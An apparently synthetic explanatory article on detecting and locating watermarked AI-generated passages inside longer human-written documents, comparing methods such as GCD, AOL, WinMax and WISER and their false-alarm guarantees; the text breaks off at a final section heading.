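# Locating watermarked segments in texts that mix human and AI writing

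## How text watermarks work and why long documents hide them

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words chosen by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone with the watermark key, the secret value that guided the word choices, can test for it. Since August 2026 the European Union has required AI companies serving its market to mark the text their systems generate, so watermarking, which began as research, now runs in widely used products.

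The usual test classifies a whole document as marked or unmarked. Many real documents are mixed-source texts, in which only some parts came from the watermarked model, such as a news article with two invented paragraphs or a thesis with a generated literature review. For these texts, detection means deciding whether a document contains any watermarked text, and localization means deciding which parts are watermarked. A test built for whole documents does badly at detection in mixed-source texts and does not attempt localization.

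### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities, the next-token distribution. It then draws a token at random from that distribution. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number determines which one the model writes. A watermark replaces or biases that random draw, using numbers computed from the key and, usually, the few preceding tokens.

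A verifier with the key can recompute those numbers and give each token a score, which is higher on average when the token is watermarked. Aaronson points out in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that the verifier needs neither the user's prompt nor the model's probabilities. This matters because someone checking a suspicious essay usually doesn't have the prompt.

The method works only where the model has several plausible next words. The word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" has to be "Mathematica", whatever the key. Factual passages and computer code contain many such forced tokens, so they carry a weaker mark.

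Three schemes recur in the research on localization.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced **KGW**, named after co-authors Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen. At each step, the key and one or more preceding tokens select a random subset of the vocabulary, the "green list", which contains a fraction γ of all tokens. The model adds a small constant δ to the logit of every green token and then samples as usual. With δ = 2, a common setting, even odds between a green and a red token become 88 to 12 in favour of green. If one red token already has a probability of 99.99%, adding δ barely changes the outcome. The token score is 1 for green and 0 for red. A human writer doesn't know the lists, so each token they write should be green with probability γ. The number of green tokens in n tokens of human text therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses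 of a biased coin.

The tosses are not quite independent, because a phrase that occurs five times gets the same colours each time. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) found slightly more false alarms than the theory predicts, and removed the excess by counting each repeated phrase once.

**Unigram** uses one fixed green list regardless of the preceding tokens, which helps the watermark survive editing. It has the same score as KGW, and in principle the same binomial distribution, but repetition is a worse problem because a word such as "the" is either always green or always red. A human text on a narrow subject that repeats a small set of words can therefore have a share of green tokens far from the expected one.

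**Gumbel** is the scheme Aaronson developed at OpenAI in 2022. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number r that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model writes the token with the largest value of log p − log(−log r), where p is the token's probability, or equivalently the largest r^(1/p). Suppose "overcast" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, while "grey" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.8. Then r^(1/p) is about 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.57 for "grey", so the model writes "grey". Over many contexts, the model still chooses each token exactly as often as it would without the watermark, so this kind of watermark need not reduce quality.

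The winning token tends to have a high r, and the token score is log(1/(1 − r)), about 1.6 for "grey" here. In human text the score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the total over n tokens follows a gamma distribution with mean n and standard deviation √n. In watermarked text the average score depends on how much choice the model had. It is 1 when only one token is possible, so forced tokens score the same as human ones on average. It rises to 1.5 when two tokens are equally likely and to about 2.1 when four are.

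### The arithmetic of dilution

For the two green-list schemes, the standard test compares the number of green tokens, G, with what human text would contain:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a surplus or shortfall that arises by chance. The z-score gives a p-value, the probability that human text would score at least as high. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses a threshold of z = 4, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 100,000. When half the vocabulary is green, sixteen green tokens in a row are enough to reach this threshold.

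A segment is an unbroken run of tokens. If a 300-token segment is 70% green, it has 210 green tokens, 60 more than the 150 expected by chance. With δ = 2, a model produces roughly this share when half of its tokens come from positions where green and red were equally likely before watermarking, and the other half from positions where the context allowed only one likely token. If the segment is pasted into a human document, the surplus stays at 60, because the human text adds none on average. But the denominator, which measures chance variation in the green count, grows with the length of the document.

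| Text tested | Surplus of green tokens | Standard deviation | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 300-token segment alone | 60 | 8.7 | 6.9 | about 2 in a trillion |
| The same segment inside 3,000 tokens | 60 | 27.4 | 2.2 | about 1 in 70 |
| The same segment inside 18,000 tokens | 60 | 67.1 | 0.9 | about 1 in 5 |

The z-score is inversely proportional to the square root of the document's length. This passage drops below z = 4 once the whole document exceeds 900 tokens, or about two pages. To reach z = 4, a marked passage of the same strength would have to be about 550 tokens long in a 3,000-token document and about 1,340 tokens long in an 18,000-token document. Gumbel scores behave the same way because their standard deviation also grows with √n.

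In *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the Unigram watermark with 300 marked tokens per document. Across three thresholds, the whole-document test detected between 0 and 3.8% of the 3,000-token documents, at most 0.5% of the 6,000-token documents, and none at 9,000 or 18,000 tokens. Detection was much better for KGW and Gumbel when a tenth of the text was marked: the same kind of test found roughly 60 to 93% of those documents, at thresholds that also flagged between 2 and 36% of human ones. Unigram probably did worse because its green list is fixed. If the green share of human documents already varies with their vocabulary, a surplus of two percentage points is hard to distinguish from that variation.

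Kirchenbauer and colleagues report, in apparent conflict with this, that watermark detection improves steadily as documents get longer, even when human text surrounds the marked part. They kept the marked share constant, at 10 or 25%, so longer documents also contained more marked text. If a tenth of the tokens are marked and 70% of those are green, z grows with document length and passes 4 at about 10,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues kept the marked passage constant and added more human text around it. Both results follow from the same formula, but the second set-up is closer to one generated paragraph in a long report.

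### Testing every segment

The obvious remedy is to test every segment separately. A document of n tokens contains n(n + 1)/2 segments, which is about 4.5 million for 3,000 tokens and 162 million for 18,000. Each test takes little computation, because a segment's green count is the difference between two running totals. But the number of tests grows with the square of the document's length, or O(n²).

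Testing so many segments also raises the number of false alarms. At z = 4, a single segment of human text has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being flagged, which is the segment-level false positive rate. Over 4.5 million segments, that gives about 140 expected false alarms, many of them overlapping, in a document written entirely by humans. The rate that matters to an accused author is the document-level false positive rate, which is the chance that an entirely human document gets flagged anywhere.

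To hold the document-level false-positive rate at 1%, a detector can require a segment's p-value to be below 1% divided by the number of segments. That raises the threshold to a z of about 5.9 for 3,000 tokens and 6.4 for 18,000. The example segment, at 6.9, exceeds both thresholds, even though the whole-document test gave only 2.2 and 0.9. Searching all segments therefore reduces sensitivity slightly, and the loss hardly grows with length. Computing time is the bigger problem. To reduce it, Zhao and colleagues use the geometric cover, a selection of only about as many segments as there are tokens.

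Three earlier approaches had already gone beyond the single whole-document test.

Aaronson never published a paper on his scheme, but Zhao and colleagues describe an interval score from a talk he gave in 2023. For the segment from token i to token j, with token scores s, it is

(s_i + … + s_j)² / (j − i) − L

where L is a constant. The aim is to choose the set of intervals with the highest total score. L acts as a fee for each interval, so that splitting a text into hundreds of lucky fragments does not pay. As printed, the formula uses raw Gumbel scores, which average 1 even in human text, and a long human interval would then score highly as well. Presumably one subtracts that average first, which turns the first term into something close to a squared z-score. Aaronson got the running time down from order n² to order n^1.5. For 18,000 tokens that is a drop from 324 million steps to 2.4 million,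 leaving constant factors aside.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) takes a cryptographic approach and proves a detection guarantee, whereas the others give a procedure. It uses empirical entropy to measure how much choice went into a stretch of text. This is −log₂ of the probability that the original model would write exactly that stretch, so a stretch with probability 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. The guarantee, called substring completeness, is that the detector recognises every contiguous stretch of the model's output whose entropy exceeds a bound, except with negligible probability. For a stretch of L tokens, the bound is of order λ√L, where λ is a security parameter that sets how small "negligible" is. As in the dilution table, the square root appears because chance variation grows with √L and the signal has to exceed it. The scheme also has a negligible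 chance of flagging text written without the key, and nobody without the key can feasibly tell its output from that of the unmarked model.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) applies the guarantee to a mixed document by running the detector on every substring and flagging the document if any substring passes. This is again a search over order n² substrings. The output is a single yes or no, although one could record which substrings passed. The theorem covers only stretches that survive intact with enough entropy, and it does not give the number of tokens of ordinary prose needed to reach that entropy.

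WinMax, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is the plainest of the three. It computes the z-score of every segment and keeps the highest:

z_max = the maximum over all i < j of [(p_j − p_i) − γ(j − i)] / √(γ(1 − γ)(j − i))

Here p_k is the number of green tokens among the first k. The highest-scoring segment also gives an estimate of where the marked text lies, but WinMax picks only one segment, so a document with three separate marked passages needs further work. The usual p-values do not apply to a maximum over many segments, because some segments score high by chance. For example, 3,000 tokens of human text will typically contain a run of ten or eleven green tokens, and that run alone has a z-score above 3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore set the threshold by running WinMax on unmarked text and measuring how high its scores get.

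In their tests, WinMax clearly beat the ordinary z-score when only a tenth of the document was marked, and did about equally well when the marked share was larger, as the arithmetic above suggests. With a quarter of the text marked, dilution only halves the z-score, and the higher threshold needed for searching offsets much of the gain. They also tried a detector that looks for unusually long runs of green tokens, and found no advantage.

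### Watermarks in use in December 2026

The main deployed scheme is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It belongs to the same family as Aaronson's. The model draws several candidate tokens from its distribution and puts them through a knockout tournament in which keyed random numbers decide each match. According to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), Google has used it on Gemini's text since 2024. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* describes an open-source version that pairs the watermark with a trained classifier for detection.

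Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that now carry the mark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control random sampling. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported in August that OpenAI's efforts centred on images and audio.

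Few people can run the tests. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that must check their own output. Aaronson complains that Google restricted access so heavily that colleagues who wanted to check student work got little use out of its detector. Without the key and the production settings, which Anthropic has not published, an outsider cannot compute the token scores needed to search for watermarked segments.

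Anthropic acknowledges that the mark may be missed in text "mixed into other writing", where it is diluted, as well as in very short passages and text that someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated.

A positive result means that Claude probably chose many of the words. Anthropic states that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading may change too few words to be detected, but a translation is marked throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Locating a watermarked paragraph therefore does not show whether Claude composed it or translated the author's own writing.

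No public description of Anthropic's or Google's detector shows it picking out marked passages in a text. Anthropic describes a check on whether a piece of text carries the mark, and mentions no breakdown by passage. Kohli (2025), in *SynthID Detector*, announced a Google portal for images, audio, video and text that would "highlight specific portions of the content most likely to be watermarked". Kohli gave details only for audio, where the portal pinpoints segments, and images, where it indicates areas. Text detection was not yet available at the time, and Kohli gave neither the size of the text passages it would highlight nor an error rate for them.

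## The method of Zhao, Liao, Wang and Li

Zhao and colleagues presented their method in July 2025 at ACL, a major conference on language technology. It has two algorithms: the Geometric Cover Detector (GCD), which tests whether a document contains any watermarked text, and the Adaptive Online Locator (AOL), which estimates which tokens are watermarked. Both use only the token scores, so they work with KGW, Unigram, Gumbel and any other watermark that gives each token a score.

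### The Geometric Cover Detector

GCD tests a fixed set of blocks instead of every segment. It cuts the document into consecutive blocks of 32 tokens, then into blocks of 64, 128 and so on, doubling the length until no larger block fits. Each block starts at a multiple of its own length. A 3,000-token document has 93 blocks of 32 tokens, 46 of 64 and 23 of 128. Across all sizes it has 181 blocks, compared with 4.5 million possible segments. The mathematical definition also includes blocks of 1 to 16 tokens, but Zhao and colleagues leave these out because a result based on so few tokens would not be convincing.

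For each block, GCD adds up the token scores and computes a p-value, using the binomial distribution for KGW and the gamma distribution for Gumbel. For Unigram, it counts each distinct token in the block once and uses a normal approximation. GCD reports that the document contains watermarked text if any block's p-value falls below a chosen level τ, which is therefore the segment-level false positive rate.

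A marked passage will rarely line up with these blocks, but it always contains a fairly large one. From any starting point, the next block of length b begins at most b − 1 tokens later, so a run of 2b − 1 tokens must contain a complete block of that length. For a 128-token block that is 255 tokens, so a 300-token passage always contains one. Guaranteeing a 256-token block takes 511 tokens. In a passage just short of such a limit, such as one of 510 tokens, the guaranteed block is only slightly more than a quarter of the passage.

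Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz designed the cover in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) for algorithms that make predictions under changing conditions. They prove that any interval splits into blocks whose lengths at least halve towards each end. For example, positions 1 to 30 split into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The largest blocks each have length 8, again just over a quarter of the interval.

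Because a z-score grows with the square root of length, a quarter of the passage has about half its z-score. The 300-token passage with 70% green tokens has a z of 6.9 on its own. A 128-token block inside it has about 90 green tokens, compared with 64 expected by chance, which gives a z of 4.5 and a p-value of about 3 in a million. A larger block can have a higher z-score even if it includes some human text. For example, a 512-token block that contains the whole passage has a z of 5.3.

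Testing fewer blocks also lowers the threshold. To keep the document-level false positive rate at 1%, GCD needs a z of about 3.9 for 3,000 tokens and 4.3 for 18,000, compared with 5.9 and 6.4 for a search over all segments. The example passage exceeds the threshold under both methods, but by a smaller margin under GCD. Short passages are harder to detect. Any run of 63 marked tokens contains a 32-token block, but that block needs 28 green tokens to reach a p-value of 1 in 100,000, and at 70% green it would have about 22.

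Because the block sizes double, each token belongs to only about log₂ n blocks, one for each size, even with the smallest blocks included. Adding up every block's scores therefore takes on the order of n log n steps, or at most 36,000 additions for 3,000 tokens.

### The Adaptive Online Locator

A block that triggers GCD shows only roughly where the watermarked segment is. AOL estimates the expected score at every token and flags those with high estimates.

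A single token's score is too noisy to locate a watermarked segment, since half of all human tokens are green when γ is 0.5. Averaging the scores in a window of neighbouring tokens reduces the noise, but no single window length works everywhere. A long window blurs the edges of a passage, and a short one leaves too much noise in the middle.

AOL avoids the choice by using Aligator, an algorithm that Baby, Zhao and Wang (2021) developed in *An Optimal Reduction of TV-Denoising to Adaptive Online Learning* to recover a signal from noisy measurements. Aligator reads the scores in order. At each token, it averages the scores so far in each block containing that token and uses each average as a prediction. It then combines these predictions, giving more weight to blocks whose earlier predictions were accurate. Deep inside a passage, the long blocks give the best predictions. Just after a boundary,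 their averages are out of date, so the short blocks gain weight.

An algorithm that reads in order has little to go on at the beginning of a document. AOL therefore treats the text as a circle:

1. It computes the score of every token.
2. It picks a random starting token, runs Aligator from there to the end of the document, and continues from the beginning until it has covered every token.
3. It repeats this from other random starting points and averages the estimates for each token. Zhao and colleagues used ten runs.
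4. It flags every token whose average estimate exceeds a threshold ζ.

Each run updates about log₂ n blocks per token, so the total time is again of order n log n, multiplied by the number of runs. But all runs process the text in the same direction, so the estimates can still lag at the start of a passage.

Aligator comes with a bound on its average squared error. Let E[s_t] be the expected score at token t and θ_t the estimate. Let J be the number of places where the expected score changes, and C the total size of those changes. Then

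(1/n) Σ (θ_t − E[s_t])² = Õ( min{ (1 + J)/n, max(1/n, (C/n)^(2/3)) } )

where Õ leaves out constants and powers of log n. (The exponent 2/3 on C follows Baby and colleagues' result; Zhao and colleagues print the formula without it.) In words, the error is small when the expected score changes in few places or by small amounts, and Aligator does not need to know in advance where the changes are or how many there are. Zhao and colleagues add a bound for each segment: over L tokens, the average squared distance between the estimates and the segment's mean expected score is at most of order 1/√L.

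These bounds are weak at the lengths in question. One marked passage in 3,000 tokens creates two changes, so the first bound is 3/3,000, or 0.001, ignoring the omitted factors. If ζ is 0.6, halfway between the human green share of 0.5 and the marked share of 0.7, a human token is flagged when its estimate is 0.1 too high. An average squared error of 0.001 still allows errors of that size on a tenth of all tokens, which is 300 tokens, as many as the marked passage contains. The segment bound is even weaker. For 300 tokens, it allows a typical error of about 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 difference between the human and marked shares.

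The original theorem's assumptions don't quite fit either. It assumes independent Gaussian noise, but green-list scores are zeros and ones, and repeated phrases receive identical scores. The expected score also varies within a marked passage, because tokens the model was forced to choose carry no mark. So the theory explains why Aligator is a sensible choice, but the evidence for AOL's accuracy comes from experiments.

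### Results on unedited text

Zhao and colleagues took news-like pages from C4, a large collection of web text, and scientific articles from a dataset they call Arxiv. They used three to five sentences from each document to prompt Llama-7B or Mistral-7B for a watermarked continuation, then replaced the original text that followed with this continuation. Each resulting document had 3,000 tokens, including a 300-token watermarked segment at a random position. They tested 500 samples per dataset, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 for the green-list schemes.

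For a fair comparison, they measured how often GCD flagged purely human documents and set the whole-document test to flag them at the same rate. The table gives the Mistral-7B results at the strictest threshold they report for each scheme. The last two columns show the average intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of tokens both flagged and actually watermarked, divided by the number that are flagged, watermarked or both.

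| Watermark and texts | Human documents flagged | Marked documents found by whole-document test | Marked documents found by GCD | IoU of AOL | IoU of RoBERTa baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, C4 | 3.7% | 69.7% | 96.0% | 0.620 | 0.238 |
| KGW, Arxiv | 3.3% | 75.7% | 96.7% | 0.571 | 0.372 |
| Unigram, C4 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.2% | 0.790 | 0.019 |
| Unigram, Arxiv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.682 | 0.249 |
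| Gumbel, C4 | 2.4% | 69.0% | 97.0% | 0.809 | 0.301 |
| Gumbel, Arxiv | 8.2% | 86.0% | 95.0% | 0.802 | 0.421 |

GCD beat the whole-document test in every setting. With Llama-7B, it found between 87% and 100% of watermarked documents at the strictest thresholds. Its weakest result, 56.6% for Unigram on scientific texts, rose to 92.0% at a looser threshold that wrongly flagged 2.8% of human documents.

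Across both models, AOL's average IoU ranged from 0.571 to 0.862. An IoU of 0.571 could mean that AOL flagged all 300 watermarked tokens plus 225 human tokens, or that it flagged only 171 of the 300 and nothing else. An IoU of 0.862 could mean that it flagged all 300 plus 48 human tokens, or only 259 of the 300 and nothing else. AOL did equally well with several passages per text, averaging an IoU of 0.802 on 200 texts of 6,000 tokens that each contained three 300-token Gumbel passages.

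The baseline for localization was easy to beat. Zhao and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text, and retrained it to classify runs of 60 token scores as marked or unmarked. It reached over 90% accuracy on its 1,000 training examples. At test time they slid the classifier along the document. A classifier that is right 90% of the time will wrongly flag about 270 of the 2,700 human tokens, so even if it finds 270 of the marked tokens, its IoU will be only about 0.47. A classifier trained on longer runs, or with a stricter cut-off, might have come closer to AOL.

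WinMax, which searches for the highest-scoring segment, is a stronger competitor. Zhao and colleagues ran it with settings of 1 and 100 tokens, which are apparently the steps between the window lengths it tries.

| Method | Seconds per document | Marked documents found | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCD | 1.24 | 99% | 0.387 |
| AOL | 2.18 | 99% | 0.718 |
| WinMax, step of 100 | 33.90 | 99% | 0.791 |
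| WinMax, step of 1 | 3,643.61 | 99% | 0.980 |

The full WinMax search took an hour per document and located the passage almost perfectly. AOL was about 1,700 times faster but much less precise. GCD's 0.387 is close to the 0.427 expected from flagging a single 128-token block in a 300-token passage.

The hour WinMax took is probably due more to the program than to the algorithm. For 4.5 million segments, an hour is 0.8 milliseconds per segment, although running totals reduce each green count to one subtraction. An efficient version should finish a document of this length in seconds. AOL's speed advantage would then matter mainly for very long documents or very large numbers of them. WinMax also had an easy task here, because it looks for only one passage and each document seems to have contained exactly one.

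### How far the false-alarm guarantee holds

GCD has a simple guarantee, known as the union bound. If each block has a chance of at most τ of a false alarm, the chance of an alarm anywhere in a human document is at most τ times the number of blocks. This holds even though the blocks overlap. Zhao and colleagues state the bound loosely as nτ, with n the number of tokens. Counting the 181 blocks actually needed for 3,000 tokens gives a tighter limit, which can be compared with the false alarms they measured:

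| Watermark | Segment-level rate τ | Limit for 181 blocks | Measured document-level rate, over both models and datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 1 in 100,000 | 0.18% | 3.3 to 6.8% |
| Gumbel | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 2.4 to 19.2% |
| Unigram | 1 in 1,000 | 18.1% | 0.1 to 3.0% |

For KGW, the measured rate is 18 to 38 times the limit. On C4 with Llama-7B it was 3.4%, or about 17 documents in 500, while the limit allows an average of less than one. Chance can't explain this excess. Blocks shorter than 32 tokens can't either, because even 16 green tokens out of 16 give a p-value above 1 in 100,000. KGW also exceeds the looser limit nτ, which is 3%, in all four settings.

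The arithmetic of the union bound is correct, so the p-values of the individual blocks must be too small. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had already found this problem and its likely cause. They ran watermark tests on 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens with ten different keys, a million tests per setting, and got far more false alarms than the theory predicted. Part of the excess came from approximating the scores with a normal distribution, and using the exact binomial and gamma distributions removed it. The rest came from repetition, and one ordinary text full of repeated line breaks received a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

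The effect can be large. Suppose a 128-token block consists of 32 different phrases-in-context that each occur four times. The block then has only 32 independent coin tosses, each counted four times, so the typical chance variation is twice what the formula assumes. A result with a reported p-value of 3 in a million would occur by chance in about 1 in 100 such blocks.

Fernandez and colleagues therefore counted each repeated phrase only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did. The measured rates then matched the theory, except that they were slightly higher for schemes that ignore context, such as Unigram. According to *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, counting repeated phrases once can also make detection more sensitive, because these phrases tend to be predictable and carry little of the mark.

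Zhao and colleagues adopted the exact distributions from Fernandez and colleagues, but their formulas for KGW and Gumbel count every token, including repeats. Only their Unigram test counts distinct tokens, and it is also the only one that stays within the limit throughout. Repetition is therefore the most likely reason the others exceed it, but it doesn't explain everything. Gumbel's rates were 2.4 to 2.6% in three settings, close enough to 1.8% that the difference could be chance, but 19.2% on scientific texts with Mistral-7B. It is unclear why the same kind of texts gave only 2.4% with Llama-7B. Unigram's low rates may also be partly luck, because it uses a single green list for every document, and a list with few common words would make all human text look clearly unmarked.

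The comparison with the whole-document test is still valid, because both methods were set to the same measured false-positive rate. But τ can't be used to guarantee authors a limit on false accusations. A university that set τ to 1 in 100,000 and checked 1,000 honest essays of this length might expect at most two false accusations. At the rates measured for KGW, it would make between 33 and 68.

The experiment on longer documents leaves a similar gap. On Unigram documents of 3,000 to 18,000 tokens, GCD's detection rate stayed at about 73, 98 and 100% for three thresholds. But Zhao and colleagues kept those thresholds fixed while the number of blocks rose from 181 to 1,120, which makes the limit on false alarms about six times as high for the longest documents. They reported no false positive rates for the longer texts. Extra human text can even raise the detection rate, because a false alarm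 in the human part counts as a success when the document also contains a marked passage. AOL's accuracy fell with length for KGW and Unigram, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using more starting points for longer texts.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta whose detector runs a similar search with the correction built in. Its windows start every half-length instead of every full length, which raises the share of a passage that a window is guaranteed to cover from a quarter to a third. The detector counts repeated phrases once. It multiplies the best window's p-value by the number of windows tested, and by a further three because it also tries the whole document and groups of windows, so the final p-value applies to the document. With 400 marked tokens, the whole-document test failed to reach a p-value of 1 in 100 in documents longer than 4,000 tokens,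 while the search stayed below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens. Splitting the 400 tokens into five pieces in an 8,000-token document weakened the search's result considerably. Sander and colleagues checked false alarms on a million Wikipedia passages, but only with the whole-passage test, so the search's false alarm rate has yet to be measured.

The union bound does not apply to AOL. If AOL ran only after GCD raised an alarm, a valid bound for GCD would limit how often any tokens are flagged in an entirely human document. It would not limit how many human sentences AOL flags next to a marked passage. That would require a bound on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged tokens that are unmarked, which AOL's threshold ζ does not provide. Later work addresses this problem directly. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) treats localization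 as a separate test for each token, and Wang, Ma and Ma (2026) prove a false discovery bound for their own method in *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization*.

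## Rival methods: change points, coarse-to-fine search and limited queries

AOL classifies each token separately, so the tokens it flags may not form whole passages. Other methods search for the passages directly. They differ in how they find the edges, how many tokens they must score and what they guarantee about false alarms.

### Passages where the score rises and falls back

*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) introduced WISER, which borrows an idea from the statistics of epidemics, where a quantity such as the number of cases rises above its usual level for a while and then returns. Similarly, the average score rises at the start of a watermarked passage and drops back to the human level at its end.

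WISER requires every marked token to have an expected score at least d above the human average. For Gumbel watermarks, d is at least 0.5 if no candidate token ever has more than half the probability. Forced tokens violate this condition. In simulations where one token usually dominated the distribution, WISER still gave stable results for Gumbel watermarks. Accuracy fell for every scheme when the text was almost entirely predictable, and for KGW when the dominant token also changed abruptly from one position to the next.

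For a text of n tokens, WISER works in four steps:

1. It cuts the text into blocks of about √n tokens, adds up the scores in each block and keeps the blocks whose total exceeds a threshold. An entirely human text has a 5% chance of having any block above this threshold.
2. It joins neighbouring kept blocks into runs and discards the short ones. The minimum length is a constant times √log n blocks.
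3. It extends each remaining run on both sides, so that the run contains the whole passage even if step 1 missed the edges.
4. Inside each extended run, it picks the interval whose removal leaves the remaining scores looking most like human text.

A text of 2,500 tokens has 50 blocks of 50 tokens, and √log n is about 2.8, so step 2 typically removes isolated blocks that scored high by luck. For Gumbel scores, the threshold in step 1 is a block total of about 75, or 1.5 per token. Marked text also averages 1.5 per token when the model chooses between two equally likely words, so a block of such text passes only about half the time. A passage where the model had little choice of words can therefore lose blocks at this stage.

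For step 4, WISER subtracts the human average and a small buffer from every score. It then chooses the interval that makes the sum of the values outside it as low as possible. Take seven Gumbel scores, with a human average of 1 and a buffer of 0.25:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Score minus 1.25 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.65 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 1.75 | −0.35 |

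Removing tokens 4 to 6 leaves a sum of −1.60, the lowest possible. Removing only token 6 leaves 0.30, because two high scores remain in the sum. Removing tokens 3 to 7 leaves −0.60, because it also removes two negative values. Without the buffer, human tokens would contribute zero on average, so the interval could extend into human text without raising the remaining sum on average.

WISER sets the buffer itself by multiplying the average surplus over the extended runs by a factor ρ, for which Bonnerjee and colleagues recommend 0.1 to 0.5. Their theory requires d, the smallest expected surplus of any marked token, to be more than twice the buffer. At ρ = 0.5, the value in their main comparisons, d would have to exceed the average surplus over the runs. Real text will often fail that condition, so those results rest more on experiment than on the theory.

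The first three steps narrow each edge down to roughly √n positions. Step 4 then tries only about √n × √n = n pairs of edges, so the total running time is of order n, apart from logarithmic factors. GCD and AOL need order n log n, so the theoretical gain is modest. In a timing test on texts with one-sixth of the tokens watermarked, WISER was the fastest method compared.

The screening also avoids mistaking the best of many intervals for a significant one when it scores high by chance, the problem that rules out ordinary p-values for WinMax. Bonnerjee and colleagues instead searched whole Gumbel texts containing five watermarked passages for up to 20 high-scoring intervals, then tested each interval. Only about a quarter of those that passed overlapped a watermarked passage.

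### What WISER's theorem covers

WISER comes with a consistency theorem, which describes what happens as texts become very long. It assumes a bounded number of marked passages, and requires every passage and every gap between passages to contain at least

C₀ · n^v · log n

tokens, where C₀ is a positive constant. The exponent v depends on how often human text produces extreme scores, and is 1/2 in the version with √n-token blocks. Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a number M such that, with probability at least 1 − ε in the limit, WISER finds the correct number of passages and gets fewer than M/d tokens wrong in each. M does not grow with the text. As the passages get longer, the errors become a vanishing share of them and the IoU approaches 1.

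For 2,500 tokens, √n · log n is about 390. The theorem gives no value for C₀, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular document is long enough. Bonnerjee and colleagues treat the requirement as sufficient rather than as a sharp limit. In a simulation that supports this view, they placed three Gumbel-watermarked passages in a text and varied the gaps between them. The chance of finding exactly three rose steeply from 0 to 1 at gaps of around √n tokens, or 50 tokens in a 2,500-token text.

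The theorem also assumes that scores for human-written text are continuous. This holds for Gumbel scores but not for KGW and Unigram, whose scores are zeros and ones, so the evidence for those schemes is again experimental.

Step 1 provides the relevant guarantee for a single document. If the threshold is correct, WISER flags at most 5% of entirely human texts, and the discarding step should lower that figure. Like GCD's bound, this limit assumes that the scores are independent, but repeated phrases make them dependent. The comparisons do not test the 5% limit because every document in them contained marked passages.

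### Change points and sliding windows

Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, had earlier treated each edge of a passage as a separate change point, a position where the statistical behaviour of the text changes. They worked with watermarks whose key is a long list of random numbers, one for each token generated. Deleting or inserting words shifts the text relative to this list, so their method takes a window of tokens around each position and looks for the stretch of the key that matches it best.

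To judge the match, it repeats the search with T random keys and computes

p = (1 + number of random keys that match at least as well) / (T + 1)

In human text these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in watermarked text they cluster near 0. The method looks for the position where the distributions of p-values before and after it differ most. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so their p-values are correlated. To test whether a difference is significant, the method reshuffles whole blocks of consecutive p-values, which preserves the correlation within each block.

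Li and colleagues prove that the probability of a human text getting a p-value of α or less is at most α. This holds however repetitive the text is, because repetition affects the results for the random keys in the same way as the result for the real key. The test therefore avoids the problem that made GCD's p-values too small. Small p-values take a lot of computing time, because the smallest possible p-value with 999 random keys is 1 in 1,000, and reaching 1 in 100,000 takes 99,999 keys. The guarantee covers each individual test but not the edges that the method finally reports.

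Detection also requires that the model had enough choice in picking tokens. For an unedited text, the probability that the test finds the watermark approaches 1 if the sum of 1 − p over the tokens grows faster than √n, where p is now each token's probability under the model.

Bonnerjee and colleagues argue that separate change points are the wrong model, because the edges of watermarked segments come in pairs. They make the same objection to a successor by Li, Liu and Li (2025), *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, but do not include that method in their comparison.

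WaterSeeker, by Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), searches from coarse to fine. It slides a window along the text to smooth the scores, marks suspicious regions, and then tries different start and end points within each region. It resembles WISER, except that its windows overlap. Bonnerjee and colleagues object that a single token that scores high by chance raises the score of every window containing it, whereas in WISER it affects only one block.

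### Results on unbroken passages

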